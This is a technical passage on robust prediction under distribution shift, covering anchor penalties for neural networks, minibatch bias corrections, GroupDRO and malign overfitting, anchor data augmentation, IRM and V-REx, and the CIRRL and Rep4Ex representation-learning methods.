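The boosted control function has lower error than least squares once the variance of A exceeds 3. The penalised fit has lower error than the boosted control function up to a variance of 19, and its training objective at γ = 9 is 1.40, exactly its error at a variance of 9. The objective again equals the worst-case error, however curved f₀ is, because the fitted function differs from f₀ only by linear terms, so the shift enters the residual linearly. In the normal example at the start, the fit differed from f₀ by a quadratic and the equality failed. The equality therefore depends on the shape of the difference between the fitted function and f₀, which an analyst cannot inspect without knowing f₀.

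## Adding an anchor penalty to a neural network's loss

A neural network trains on small random batches, so it can use far more data than a kernel method, and adding the anchor penalty to its loss takes a few lines of code. As with trees, the linear shift guarantee does not hold. In a network, the penalty can also fail to achieve the weaker goal of keeping mean residuals constant.

### The loss on a minibatch

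Let f be the network and μₑ its mean residual in environment e. With environment labels as anchors, the objective is

E[(Y − f(X))²] + (γ − 1) Σₑ wₑ μₑ².

Each training step estimates the anchor penalty from a minibatch, a small sample of the data. A minibatch drawn from the pooled data may contain only one or two patients from a given hospital, which is too few to estimate that hospital's mean residual. Londschien therefore recommends drawing a fixed number of observations from each environment (here, each hospital).

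1. Train for a few passes through the data on the ordinary loss.

2. Pick some or all of the environments at random, draw m observations from each, and split each group of m into two halves.

3. Compute the residuals. For regression, r = y − f(x). For two classes coded 0 and 1, r = y − p, where p is the predicted probability of class 1.

4. For each environment, let aₑ be the average residual in the first half and bₑ the average in the second.

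5. Take a gradient step on Σₑ wₑLₑ + κ Σₑ wₑaₑbₑ. For regression, Lₑ is the mean squared residual in environment e and κ = γ − 1. For classification, Lₑ is the mean negative log-likelihood and κ = (γ − 1)/2.

6. After each pass, compute the error on held-out data, and keep the weights that did best.

The score residual of the logistic model is y − p. Its mean in a hospital is the event rate minus the average predicted risk, so the penalty pushes each hospital's average predicted risk toward its event rate. With more than two classes, the residual for class k is 1{y = k} − pₖ, and the total penalty is the sum over classes.

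For a continuous anchor, aᵀQ⁻¹b replaces Σₑ wₑaₑbₑ, where a and b are the averages of rA in the two halves and Q = E[AAᵀ]. Q does not depend on the network, so the analyst can compute it once from all the data.

### Why the penalty needs two halves

The obvious estimate of μₑ² is the square of the average of all m residuals. That square contains each residual multiplied by itself, so on average it equals μₑ² + σₑ²/m, where σₑ² is the residual variance. The expected loss is then

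Σₑ wₑ { γμₑ² + [1 + (γ − 1)/m] σₑ² }.

Relative to the noise, the mean residuals have an effective weight of γ/(1 + (γ − 1)/m), which never exceeds m.

| Nominal γ | m = 1 | m = 8 | m = 32 | m = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| 33 | 1 | 6.6 | 16.5 | 29.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 7.5 | 24.4 | 72.1 |

This is Londschien's finite-sample bias, with the size of the environment replaced by m, the number of its observations in the batch. Having data on 100,000 patients from a hospital doesn't reduce the bias if each batch contains only 32 of them. Longer training doesn't reduce it either, because each step follows, on average, the gradient of the wrong objective.

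The bias also matters in classification. If 5 per cent of patients have the event, the residual variance is about 0.0475. With m = 32, noise alone adds as much to the penalty as a real gap of 3.9 percentage points between predicted and actual risk.

The two halves contain different patients, so their noise is independent and aₑbₑ equals μₑ² on average. The price is a higher variance. Londschien removes the bias in another way, by subtracting an estimate of the noise from the squared average μ̂²:

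μ̂² − σ̂²/(m − 1).

This equals the average of rᵢrⱼ over all pairs of different observations in the batch, so it uses pairs within each half as well as across the halves. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a third formula for its own penalty, which multiplies the first observation of one batch by the first of another, the second by the second, and so on. The table compares the four estimates for 32 normal residuals with mean 0 and variance 1.

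| Estimate of μ² | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Square of the average | 0.031 | 0.044 |
| Product of two half-batch averages | 0 | 0.063 |
| Average over all pairs | 0 | 0.045 |
| Average over 16 matched pairs | 0 | 0.250 |

Averaging over all pairs removes the bias with very little extra computation, so it is usually the best choice. The half-batch product is simpler to code and easier to extend to other penalties.

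Unbiased estimates can be negative, which creates a new risk. If every batch consists of different patients, the loss for environment e, averaged over all possible batches, is

γμ̂ₑ² + [1 − (γ − 1)/(nₑ − 1)] σ̂ₑ²,

where the hats now refer to all nₑ training observations in the environment. When γ exceeds nₑ, the bracket is negative. A flexible network can then lower the loss without limit by spreading the residuals further apart. An analyst can avoid this by keeping γ below the size of the smallest environment or by sampling with replacement. Sampling with replacement keeps the average loss above zero, but it brings back the limit of nₑ on the effective weight.

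DRIG has a more serious version of the same weakness. With two equally weighted environments and γ = 9, its objective is 4.5R₁ − 3.5R₀, where R₀ is the error in the reference environment and R₁ is the error in the other. In the linear theorem, R₁ is never smaller than R₀. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* points out that this ordering can fail for a nonlinear predictor, although its objective can still be computed. If a network's inputs reveal the environment, training can push the DRIG objective towards minus infinity by making predictions worse in the reference environment.

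### The taxi network

Few published studies test the anchor penalty on neural networks. Londschien and colleagues used linear models and boosted trees on intensive care data, and the nonlinear simulation in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* uses a penalty that needs no anchor. The clearest example is the network Londschien fitted to the New York taxi data.

The network has three hidden layers of 64 units. Each batch of 8,352 trips contained 32 from each of 261 pickup zones, drawn with replacement. Londschien trained the network for five passes on squared error, then for another 25 on the CVaR anchor loss with the noise correction, and kept the weights with the lowest average error over the worst 10 per cent of zones in held-out July trips. The results for the worst zones, reported as medians over three random starts, improved as they did for the linear models and trees.

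The experiment shows that the penalty can work in a network under favourable conditions. The network has roughly 10,000 weights and was trained on 5.4 million trips, so it could not memorise them. The CVaR version also needs large batches, because it must identify the worst zones at every step. Londschien mentions running averages of the mean residuals as an alternative, but these become outdated as the network changes.

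### Networks that fit the training data exactly

A larger network can fit every training outcome, as can anchor boosting that runs too long, and this reduces the penalty to zero. The penalty then doesn't affect which of the many perfect fits training reaches. The same happens in classification as the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1. Practitioners often train image models to this point deliberately because it rarely harms average accuracy.

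The best evidence comes from GroupDRO, which minimises the largest loss over groups of training data. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) defined the groups by combining the label with a misleading attribute. In their Waterbirds data, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, the label is hair colour and the misleading attribute is gender. In MultiNLI, the label is whether one sentence contradicts another, and the misleading attribute is the presence of words such as "never".

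The table gives the test accuracy in the worst group, in per cent, first for ordinary training and then for GroupDRO.

| Data | Standard training | Strong penalty on weights | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0, 76.9 | 21.3, 84.6 | 6.7, 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1, 41.1 | 37.8, 86.7 | 25.0, 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7, 66.4 | no gain | 66.0, 77.7 |

Under standard training, both methods fitted at least 99 per cent of the training examples even in the worst group, and GroupDRO helped only on Waterbirds. When regularisation prevented a perfect fit, GroupDRO gained between 12 and 79 percentage points over ordinary training. Regularisation alone did not help the rare groups. On Waterbirds and CelebA it made ordinary training much worse for them, because a network that cannot fit every example loses accuracy where examples are few.

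Sagawa and colleagues needed unusually strong regularisation, raising the weight penalty from 0.0001 to 1 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. Their objective differs from the anchor penalty, but the reason for the failure applies to both. Each objective has the same value for every solution with zero training loss.

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that fitting the training data perfectly can rule out invariance. In their model, the inputs of a linear classifier contain a core signal, which has the same relation to the label in every environment, and a spurious signal, whose strength θ varies between −1 and 1 across environments. The training data come from two environments and have more input dimensions than observations.

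They show that in some settings of this kind, every learning rule that separates the training classes by a given margin has, with probability at least 99 per cent, a worst-case error over θ of at least one half, which is no better than random guessing. Classifiers that are both invariant and perfect on the training data exist in these settings, but no algorithm can identify them from the data. In so many dimensions, a learned classifier is effectively a weighted sum of the training examples. Fitting all of them requires substantial weight on the examples in which the spurious signal is strong, so the sum contains that signal.

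In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, V-REx, GroupDRO and the penalty of Arjovsky and colleagues beat ordinary training in low dimensions. This advantage disappeared as the dimension grew and the models began to fit the training data perfectly. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) likewise warns that networks with many parameters depend even more on diverse training environments.

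Wald and colleagues propose a two-phase remedy. They first fit one classifier per environment on half of the data, and these classifiers may fit that half perfectly. They then use the other half to combine the classifiers' outputs, and impose invariance only at this stage. With two environments, the second phase fits only two coefficients, so it cannot memorise the data. In the same settings, this procedure achieves any chosen worst-case error with high probability.

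They also tested a version of the method on Waterbirds, using a linear classifier on random features computed from a frozen, pretrained image network. They penalized the difference in missed waterbirds between the two backgrounds. In a single-phase fit, the penalty stopped working at about 1,000 features, where the training error reached zero. In the two-phase fit, it reduced the difference by an average of 20 per cent, regardless of the number of features.

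This is close to a test of an anchor penalty on frozen features, but it uses a different penalty. An anchor version would only require training the network on half of each hospital's patients, freezing it, and fitting a linear anchor regression from its last hidden layer to the outcome on the other half. The linear fit has an exact solution and uses each hospital's average over all its held-out patients, so it has no minibatch bias. It needs many more held-out patients than features, since otherwise it can fit their outcomes perfectly too.

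Whichever remedy the analyst chooses, each hospital's mean residual is worth comparing between training and held-out patients. If the training mean is near zero and the held-out mean is not, the penalty no longer has an effect.

### Equal mean residuals for the wrong reason

Even when the network leaves some residuals, with K hospitals the penalty imposes at most K conditions on thousands or millions of weights. If the inputs reveal which hospital a patient came from, the network can meet these conditions without dropping any unstable feature.

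In the first worked example, X = A + H and Y = H + ε, with A = −1 at one hospital and A = 1 at the other. Now add an input S, such as a mark that a scanner leaves on every image, and suppose that S equals A in training. The rule X − S equals H, so its residual is ε. Its training error is 1 and its mean residual is zero at both hospitals, so its objective is 1 for every γ. The best linear rule in X alone has an objective of 1.9 at γ = 9.

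Suppose a third hospital has A = 3 but uses the same scanner as the second, so S = 1. The rule X − S then has an error of (3 − 1)² + 1 = 5, compared with 1.9 for the rule without S. The linear theorem still holds, because its robustness set covers only shifts that move X and S by equal amounts. In a linear model, the analyst could see S among the predictors and remove it, but a network can learn its own version of S from image borders, the way values are rounded or the pattern of missing tests.

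*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves a related result for the penalty of Arjovsky and colleagues. It constructs a predictor that equals the best invariant one on all but an exponentially small fraction of the training data and uses the unstable features everywhere else. The penalty is nearly the same for both predictors. If the relation between the unstable features and the label reverses at test time, the constructed predictor does much worse than chance. The anchor penalty is no less vulnerable to this construction, because it also averages over the training data.

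### Anchor data augmentation

Anchor regression can also be used with a network by changing the training data and leaving the loss as it is. Linear anchor regression is least squares on transformed data, and *Anchor Data Augmentation* (Schneider, Goshtasbpour and Perez-Cruz, 2023) uses that transformation to create extra training examples. Its anchors are clusters found by k-means, an algorithm that groups similar observations, so the method needs no environment labels.

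For each minibatch, the method draws γ uniformly between 1/α and α, where α > 1 is a tuning parameter unrelated to the α of CVaR. It applies the anchor transformation to X and Y and then divides by a factor that, for clusters, equals √γ. The result is

x̃ = x̄ + (x − x̄)/√γ,  ỹ = ȳ + (y − ȳ)/√γ,

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the observation's cluster in the batch. Values of γ above 1 pull each example towards the centre of its cluster, and values below 1 push it away.

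The division adapts the transformation to nonlinear data. The original transformation moves whole clusters away from the overall mean, so the moved points no longer lie on a curved relation between X and Y. Dividing keeps the cluster centres in place, and the new points lie close to the curve if the clusters are small. For example, if Y = X² and γ = 4, a point one standard deviation s from its cluster's centre ends up 0.75s² above the curve, which is 0.0075 when s = 0.1 and 0.75 when s = 1.

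The division also removes most of the protection against shifts. For a linear rule with fixed clusters, the average loss over the random γ is the ordinary anchor objective, up to a constant factor, with a single value of γ:

(α − 1/α) / (2 ln α).

This is 1.08 for α = 2 and only 2.15 for α = 10, so the method stays close to least squares.

Schneider and colleagues compared their method with C-Mixup, which creates new examples by averaging pairs with similar outcomes. The table gives root mean squared errors averaged over three runs, with errors for the crime and gaming (SkillCraft) data taken from the worst test domain.

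| Data | Test data | No augmentation | C-Mixup, rerun | Anchor augmentation | C-Mixup, as first published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerofoil noise | similar | 2.758 | 2.800 | 2.360 | 2.717 |
| Air pollution | similar | 0.529 | 0.516 | 0.515 | 0.509 |
| Exchange rates | similar | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| Electricity use | similar | 0.058 | 0.057 | 0.059 | 0.057 |
| Coloured clothing images | shifted | 0.164 | 0.158 | 0.175 | 0.146 |
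| Crime rates | other states | 0.170 | 0.165 | 0.156 | 0.146 |
| Gaming skill | other leagues | 7.906 | 8.223 | 6.877 | 7.362 |

Anchor augmentation beat the rerun of C-Mixup on five of these seven data sets, but it beat the published C-Mixup results only on the aerofoil and gaming data. On an eighth data set, where the task is to predict how drugs bind to proteins, it was again better than the rerun and worse than the published figure. Schneider and colleagues tuned their own method by grid search but ran C-Mixup with its published settings.

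The method raised the error on the clothing images, and in their illustration with 20 points from a cosine curve, the widest range of γ raised the error from 0.097 to 0.470. They nevertheless write that they found no case in which the method did harm. The gains were largest with little training data. On California house prices, the network did better without augmentation once it had enough data.

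This pattern suggests ordinary regularisation. Schneider and colleagues say their method inherits the generalisation properties of anchor regression, and they cite Rothenhäusler and colleagues' advice to use an indicator of separate data sets as the anchor. But the linear theorem does not apply when clusters replace that indicator, because it requires that no other variable in the model causes the anchor, and the predictors determine the cluster.

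An anchor penalty based on clusters of X would have no effect with enough data and a flexible network, because the least-squares target, E[Y | X], has a mean residual of zero at every value of X and therefore in every cluster. Clusters that also depend on Y would change the target, but not in a useful way. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting data on arbitrary variables can introduce spurious correlations and destroy the invariance the analyst is looking for.

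### Gradients, risks and mean residuals

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, uses real environment labels to look for features of X for which the same final layer is optimal in every environment. The practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the network's output by a number w and penalises the squared derivative of each environment's loss with respect to w, at w = 1. For squared error, this derivative is −2E[f(X)r], where r = Y − f(X) is the residual and the expectation is taken within the environment.

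If the final layer adds a constant c instead of multiplying by w, the derivative at c = 0 is −2E[r], and its square is four times the squared mean residual. The anchor penalty thus tests whether adding a constant would improve the predictions in an environment, while IRMv1 tests whether rescaling them would. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced V-REx, which makes the average squared residuals equal across environments.

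Two small examples show how much the choice matters. The first comes from Arjovsky and colleagues:

X₁ = noise,  Y = X₁ + noise,  X₂ = Y + noise.

The first two noise terms have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and the third always has variance 1. The causal coefficients are (1, 0). The second example reuses X = A + H and Y = H + ε, with A = ±1 and no scanner mark. Its causal coefficient is 0. The table gives the linear rule that each method approaches as its penalty grows.

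| Method | Noise levels differ | Means differ |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (0.06, 0.94) | 0.5 |
| Anchor penalty | (0.06, 0.94) | 0 |
| IRMv1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| V-REx | (0, 1) | 0.5 |

In the first example every variable has mean zero in both environments, so the anchor penalty has no effect. V-REx replaces the causal rule, whose errors are 10 and 20, with one that uses only X₂, whose error is 1 in both environments. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges this sensitivity to noisy environments, which was described earlier. If X₂ later becomes pure noise with variance 1 in the quieter environment, the error of the V-REx rule rises to 21, while that of the causal rule stays at 10.

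In the second example, the two shifts have the same size and opposite signs. The least-squares rule has the same error and the same optimal scale at both hospitals, so neither V-REx nor IRMv1 changes it. Only the mean residuals differ between the hospitals. If IRMv1's final layer had both a multiplier and a constant, its penalty would include the derivatives with respect to both, and IRMv1 would recover the causal rule in both examples.

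Colored MNIST, an image classification task that Arjovsky and colleagues constructed, shows that a classifier can have mean residuals near zero and still fail in a new environment. The label depends on the shape of a handwritten digit, which predicts it correctly 75 per cent of the time. The digit's colour matches the label in 80 per cent of images in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other and 10 per cent in the test data. Both labels and both colours are about equally common in the training and test data. A network that predicts 0.85 for one colour and 0.15 for the other therefore has a mean residual of about zero in both training environments, so its anchor penalty is also about zero. Its mean residual is still about zero in the test data, although the network is wrong 90 per cent of the time there.

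IRM's theory is also limited to linear models. With d inputs and a representation of rank r, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to all valid environments if the training environments are sufficiently diverse and number more than d − r + d/r. For 10 inputs and rank 5, that means at least eight environments. They tried to formulate a similar condition for nonlinear representations but report that they could not prove it.

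## Learning features in which the shifts are additive

A shift that is not additive in the raw predictors may be additive on another scale. If a hospital doubles every dose of a drug, the blood concentration rises more in patients whose concentration was already high, but its logarithm rises by the same amount in everyone. An analyst who knows the right scale can transform the predictors and use a linear method.

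Sola and colleagues' method, CIRRL (causality-inspired robustness via representation learning), tries to learn from the data the scale on which the shifts are additive. They describe it as the first causality-inspired method with a finite-radius guarantee in nonlinear settings. The guarantee is exact if the learned features are exact, but they give no bound for features that are only approximately correct.

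### The model

Let φ* be an unknown map that turns the d predictors into k features, Z = φ*(X), with k no larger than d. In environment e, the features and the outcome follow a linear structural model:

(Z, Y) = B(Z, Y) + ε + δₑ.

The noise ε has mean zero, and its entries may be correlated, which allows for hidden confounding. The shift δₑ is independent of ε and equals zero in a reference environment. At test time a new shift v, also independent of ε, replaces δₑ, while φ*, B and the distribution of ε stay the same. The robustness set is

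{ v : E[vvᵀ] ⪯ γ Σₑ wₑ E[δₑδₑᵀ] }.

X can therefore be a curved function of the features, but the features must affect one another and the outcome linearly.

### The algorithm

CIRRL learns the features with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress and then reconstruct the data. It then fits DRIG, the robust linear method that uses both means and variances, to those features.

1. *Reconstruct X.* An encoder φ̂ maps X to k features. A decoder takes these features and some random noise and produces a reconstruction X̂. With X̂′ a second reconstruction from the same features and fresh noise, the loss is

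 E‖X − X̂‖ − ½ E‖X̂ − X̂′‖.

The first term is small when the reconstructions are close to X, and the second lowers the loss when they differ from each other. The loss is lowest when the reconstructions have the same distribution as X given the features. Squared error would make the decoder return only the average X given the features.

2. *Make the features normal within each environment.* A third network, the prior network, takes the environment label and draws a vector G from a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on the label. With G′ a second draw, the additional loss is

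 E‖φ̂(X) − G‖ − ½ E‖G − G′‖.

For a fixed encoder, this is lowest when G has the same distribution as the features in each environment. Training the networks together therefore encourages the features to follow a mixture of normal distributions.

3. *Train all three networks* on the reconstruction loss plus a multiple of the additional loss. Sola and colleagues use a multiple of 0.1.

4. *Centre.* Subtract the reference environment's averages from the features and the outcome.

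5. *Fit the linear rule.* Let Mₑ be the average of ẐẐᵀ in environment e, where Ẑ are the centred features, and let mₑ be the average of ẐY. The DRIG coefficients are

 b̂ = [(1 − γ)M₀ + γ Σₑ wₑMₑ]⁻¹ [(1 − γ)m₀ + γ Σₑ wₑmₑ].

The last sum in the published formula uses the reference environment's outcomes, but differentiating the objective gives the outcomes of environment e. This looks like a misprint, and code based on the paper would need to correct it. Predicting for a new patient requires only X, not an environment label.

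Unless something fixes the scale of the features, training can also make the additional loss negligible without making the features normal. If the encoder and the prior network shrink their outputs a hundredfold and the decoder reverses the shrinkage, the reconstruction loss stays the same and the additional loss falls a hundredfold. Standardising the encoder's output prevents this.

### Why recovery up to an affine map is enough

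No method can recover φ* exactly, because the data look the same if the features are rescaled or mixed linearly and the decoder reverses the change. CIRRL only needs the encoder to satisfy

φ̂(X) = Nφ*(X) + m

for some invertible matrix N and vector m. The true features average zero in the reference environment, so centring removes m. A linear rule with coefficients b then predicts

bᵀNZ = (Nᵀb)ᵀZ,

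which is a linear rule on the true features with coefficients Nᵀb. The DRIG theorem applies to it directly. For every b, the DRIG objective on the learned features equals the largest error over the robustness set. Since N is invertible, every linear rule on the true features is also available on the learned ones, so the best rule gives the same predictions either way.

To see this, put the earlier DRIG example on a logarithmic scale:

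log X = δₑ + H,  Y = H + ε,

where the shift δₑ in the second environment is normal. At γ = 9 the robust rule is 0.1 log X, with a worst-case error of 1.9, as before. Suppose the encoder learns 2 log X + 5 instead of log X. Centring removes the 5, DRIG halves the coefficient to 0.05, and the predictions and the guarantee are the same.

Sola and colleagues also state a stronger theorem, that the CIRRL rule has the lowest worst-case error of all square-integrable functions of X, including nonlinear ones. The theorem assumes that ε and v have elliptical distributions, such as the normal, that the shift's average effect on Y passes only through the features, and that X contains no information about Y beyond the features.

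The proof requires ε + v to be elliptical, which does not follow from ε and v each being elliptical. It also shows that a linear rule is best under each single shift and concludes that a linear rule has the lowest worst-case error, but that conclusion does not follow in general.

Both gaps close if the noise is normal and the set includes normal shifts. A normal shift with mean zero and the largest allowed second moments is the worst case for every linear rule. Under that shift, the best function of any kind is linear, so no function can have a lower worst-case error than the best linear rule.

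### When the data determine the features

Sola and colleagues rely on other work for the affine recovery of the features, mainly *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022). Kivva and colleagues assume that X = f(Z), possibly with independent noise of known distribution, where Z follows a mixture of normal distributions and f is piecewise affine, as in a network with ReLU activations. If f is weakly injective, which allows some values of X to come from more than one Z, the distribution of X determines the distribution of Z up to an affine map.

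Sola and colleagues cite this version, but it is not enough for CIRRL, which has to compute each patient's features. Suppose Z is standard normal in two dimensions, and an encoder rotates each point around the origin by an angle equal to its distance from the origin. The rotation leaves the distribution of the features unchanged, but a linear rule on the rotated features is no longer linear in Z. The rotated features also stay normal in any environment that only rescales Z, so the prior network cannot detect the problem there.

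Kivva and colleagues prove that the data determine f itself, up to an affine map, if f is also continuous and fully injective. CIRRL needs this stronger condition. Their counterexamples show that the result fails if either the normal mixture or the piecewise affine form is dropped without a replacement.

The other source is *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022). Its theorem allows the features to have any distribution whose support has a non-empty interior, but it requires the true and learned decoders to be polynomials of the same degree. The paper's one-dimensional example shows why the degree condition helps. If both decoders have degree two, perfect reconstruction makes both the learned feature ẑ and its square ẑ² polynomials of degree at most two in the true feature z. If ẑ had degree two, ẑ² would have degree four, so ẑ must be linear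 in z.

The theorem also requires at least as many predictors as the polynomial has terms, unless most of the coefficients are zero. For example, a cubic decoder with two features or a quadratic decoder with three requires at least ten predictors.

A more recent result, from *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues, 2025), suits environments with fixed shifts. It assumes that the features are normal with the same covariance in every environment and that each environment shifts their mean. The decoder must be noiseless but can be any smooth, invertible function. If the analyst knows the number of features k, and the shifts relative to the reference environment span all k dimensions, the data determine the standardised features up to a rotation. Spanning all k dimensions requires at least k environments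 besides the reference.

If the δₑ are fixed vectors and the noise is normal, this theorem gives the recovery that CIRRL requires without assuming that the decoder is polynomial or piecewise affine. It does not cover random shifts that change the spread of the features, which DRIG was designed to handle.

### Features that are only approximately right

These theorems assume an exact match to the distribution of X, which a finite sample cannot provide. Kivva and colleagues leave open how many observations are enough.

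A simple bound shows what matters. Write the learned features as Nφ*(X) + m plus an error, and let η be the root mean square of that error in the test environment, after centring. By the triangle inequality, the root mean squared error of the prediction is at most

√(worst-case error of the rule Nᵀb on the true features) + ‖b‖η.

The training data do not determine η, because the features can be accurate in training and inaccurate after a shift. In the example above, suppose the encoder learns Z + 0.1Z² instead of Z = log X. The two have a correlation of 0.97 in the pooled training data. The table compares the resulting rules at γ = 9. Every shift in the table has a mean square of 9, so it lies inside the robustness set.

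| | Exact feature | Approximate feature |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | 1.90 | 1.91 |
| Error at a shift of 3 | 1.90 | 1.86 |
| Error at a shift of −3 | 1.90 | 1.97 |
| Error at a shift of 30 in 1 per cent of cases, otherwise 0 | 1.90 | 3.03 |

The approximate feature does little harm under the fixed shifts, partly because the robust coefficient is small. Under the rare large shift, its error is well above the guaranteed value, and rarer, larger shifts with the same mean square would increase the error without limit.

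A good fit to the data does not guarantee good features either. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models in one class can both be arbitrarily close to the maximum likelihood and still have entirely dissimilar representations. It also defines a different distance between distributions and proves that models close in that distance have similar representations, up to a linear map. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) notes that a slight violation of the assumptions can invalidate an identifiability result, even when the violation is hard to detect from the data.

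Some results allow small violations. Ahuja and colleagues prove approximate affine recovery when a polynomial closely approximates the decoder. Turning such a result into a guarantee for CIRRL would still require showing that the features stay accurate under the test shifts.

### When the structural model is wrong

The guarantee can also fail with a perfect autoencoder if the shifts or the outcome do not fit the model. Suppose a new laboratory's device adds a constant to every concentration. If the correct feature is the logarithm of the concentration, the added constant changes it more at low concentrations than at high ones. The shift in the feature then depends on the noise, and the cross term in the linear proof no longer vanishes.

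A change in X can also be unrelated to the true features, such as a new scanner mark on an image. The encoder was not trained on such images, so its output for them can be anything.

The guarantee can hold even when too few features are learned. The objective equals the worst-case error even if N is not invertible, so a learned feature that is a linear combination of the true ones loses accuracy but keeps the guarantee. However, an autoencoder that must compress two features into one is not trained to combine them linearly.

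Extra features create a different risk. If the encoder outputs both Z and Z², a linear rule on its features can be quadratic in Z. This allows the earlier counterexample, in which a quadratic fit had an error of 12 while the objective was 1.33.

The outcome must also be linear in the features. If Y = Z² + noise, a shift of size v in Z changes the average outcome by v², so the squared error of any linear rule grows like v⁴ for large v. Adding Z² as a feature makes the outcome linear in the features, but a shift in Z is not additive in Z².

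Sola and colleagues do not bound the error from any of these violations.

The same requirement excludes most ready-made features, including those of the Gaussian kernel. Features from the last layer of a pretrained network may predict the outcome well, but ordinary pretraining doesn't ensure that differences between hospitals are additive in them. An analyst can still fit DRIG to such features and may get a good predictor, but there is no longer a proof that the objective is a worst-case error over structural shifts.

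The data can reveal some violations. If the shifts are additive and fixed, only the mean of the features' distribution differs between environments. If the shifts are additive and random, the features in any environment must have at least as much variance in every direction as in the reference environment. Features can pass the relevant check and still not fit the model.

An analyst with unlabelled data from a new hospital can also compare the second moments of its centred features with (1 − γ)M₀ + γ Σₑ wₑMₑ. If the hospital's second moments are larger in some direction, the shift is outside the robustness set. Otherwise, the shift may still be outside the set, because shifts that act directly on Y cannot be detected from X.

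### How CIRRL performs

Sola and colleagues compared CIRRL with two neural networks of similar architecture, one trained by ordinary error minimisation and the other by IRM. They plot the results but give no tables of errors.

The simulated data had two features, ten predictors and a polynomial decoder. The training data were 2,000 observations from a reference environment and 2,000 from each of four shifted environments. In the test data, the second moments of the shift were η times their training average. Here η denotes the strength of the shift, and the main experiments used η = 10. The test shift therefore lies exactly on the boundary of the robustness set when γ = 10.

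CIRRL had a lower test error than both networks, and IRM did worse than ordinary training. Sola and colleagues suggest that IRM did badly because it guards against arbitrarily strong shifts, while the shifts here were finite. CIRRL's error also rose when γ was too large, for the same reason.

This design matches the theorem's structural model, but neither of the recovery theorems that Sola and colleagues cite covers it exactly. The theorem of Kivva and colleagues requires the true decoder to be piecewise affine, but here it is polynomial. The theorem of Ahuja and colleagues requires the learned decoder to be polynomial, and this one is a neural network. The good results therefore suggest that recovery can work in cases the theorems don't cover.

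In another simulation, the test data followed a chi-squared distribution, which is not elliptical, and CIRRL kept its advantage. Sola and colleagues conclude that the elliptical assumption could probably be relaxed. The simulation bears only on the claim that no nonlinear function does better, because the equality between objective and worst-case error does not require that assumption. They did not test shifts that are nonlinear in the features.

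The real data were the single-cell measurements that Shen and colleagues used for DRIG, with the same training environments. The test environments again had perturbations of other genes.

CIRRL generally had lower errors than the two networks, especially at larger values of γ. The improvement levelled off above about γ = 10, and the median error across test environments rose slightly at the highest values.

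The number of features was harder to choose for the single-cell data than for the simulation. In the simulation, the training loss fell sharply between one feature and two and then stabilised, correctly indicating two features. The loss curve for the single-cell data had no clear bend. Its most visible bend was at two features, and Sola and colleagues used one more than that, three. With nine predictors and three features, the polynomial theorem covers a quadratic decoder only if many of its coefficients are zero.

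Sola and colleagues did not compare their method with linear DRIG, the most important baseline, which already does well on these data. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether the learned features helped or whether the gain came from the DRIG step alone. There is some reason to doubt that the features helped, because on a different set of gene perturbations, von Kügelgen and colleagues found that their nonlinear autoencoder did better than earlier deep-learning methods but only about as well as its linear counterpart.

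### Rep4Ex: predicting at a known new anchor value

A worst-case guarantee is useful when the analyst does not know what the next shift will be. Sometimes the analyst does know, for example because a hospital plans to raise a dose beyond the range in the data. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, developed Rep4Ex for this problem. Their model is

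Z = M₀A + V,  X = g₀(Z),  Y = ℓ(Z) + U.

The anchor A is independent of the noise terms V and U, which may depend on each other because of hidden confounding. The function ℓ can be nonlinear, unlike in CIRRL, but A must affect Z linearly and may affect Y only through Z.

Rep4Ex trains an autoencoder with a penalty that makes the average of the features a linear function of the anchor A. It then regresses the features linearly on A and keeps the residuals V̂, which capture the confounding, as in a control function approach. Next it fits Y as a sum of two flexible functions, one of the features and one of V̂. To predict the average outcome at a new anchor value a, it uses the linear regression to predict the features at a, adds each observed V̂ to that prediction, and averages the fitted function of the features over the resulting values, with a correction for the function's constant.

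The linearity penalty is enough to recover the features up to an affine map. Let h be the composition of g₀ followed by the encoder, so the learned features are h(Z).

1. The penalty makes the average of h(M₀a + V) linear in a, so its derivative with respect to a is constant.

2. The average slope of h, weighted by the distribution of V around M₀a, is therefore the same for every a in the training range.

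3. If V has an analytic density and the training range contains an open set, the same holds for every a.

4. If the characteristic function of V has no zeros, only a constant slope can have a constant average at every position. Hence h is affine.

The condition on V in the last step is necessary. If V were uniform between 0 and 1, the encoder could learn Z + 0.1 sin(2πZ), which is not affine in Z. The average feature would still be linear in the anchor, because the sine averages to zero over every interval of length 1.

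The open-set condition rules out environment labels, such as hospital labels. The average of any feature given the label is a linear function of dummy variables, so the penalty is always zero and cannot select the right encoder. Rep4Ex also needs at least as many anchor variables as features.

| | CIRRL | Rep4Ex |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | environment labels | continuous variables, at least one per feature |
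| Effect of the features on Y | linear | any differentiable function |
| Shifts that act directly on Y | allowed | not allowed |
| Needed at test time | X | the new anchor value, plus X for individual predictions |
| What the theory provides | worst-case error over bounded shifts | average outcome at the new anchor value |

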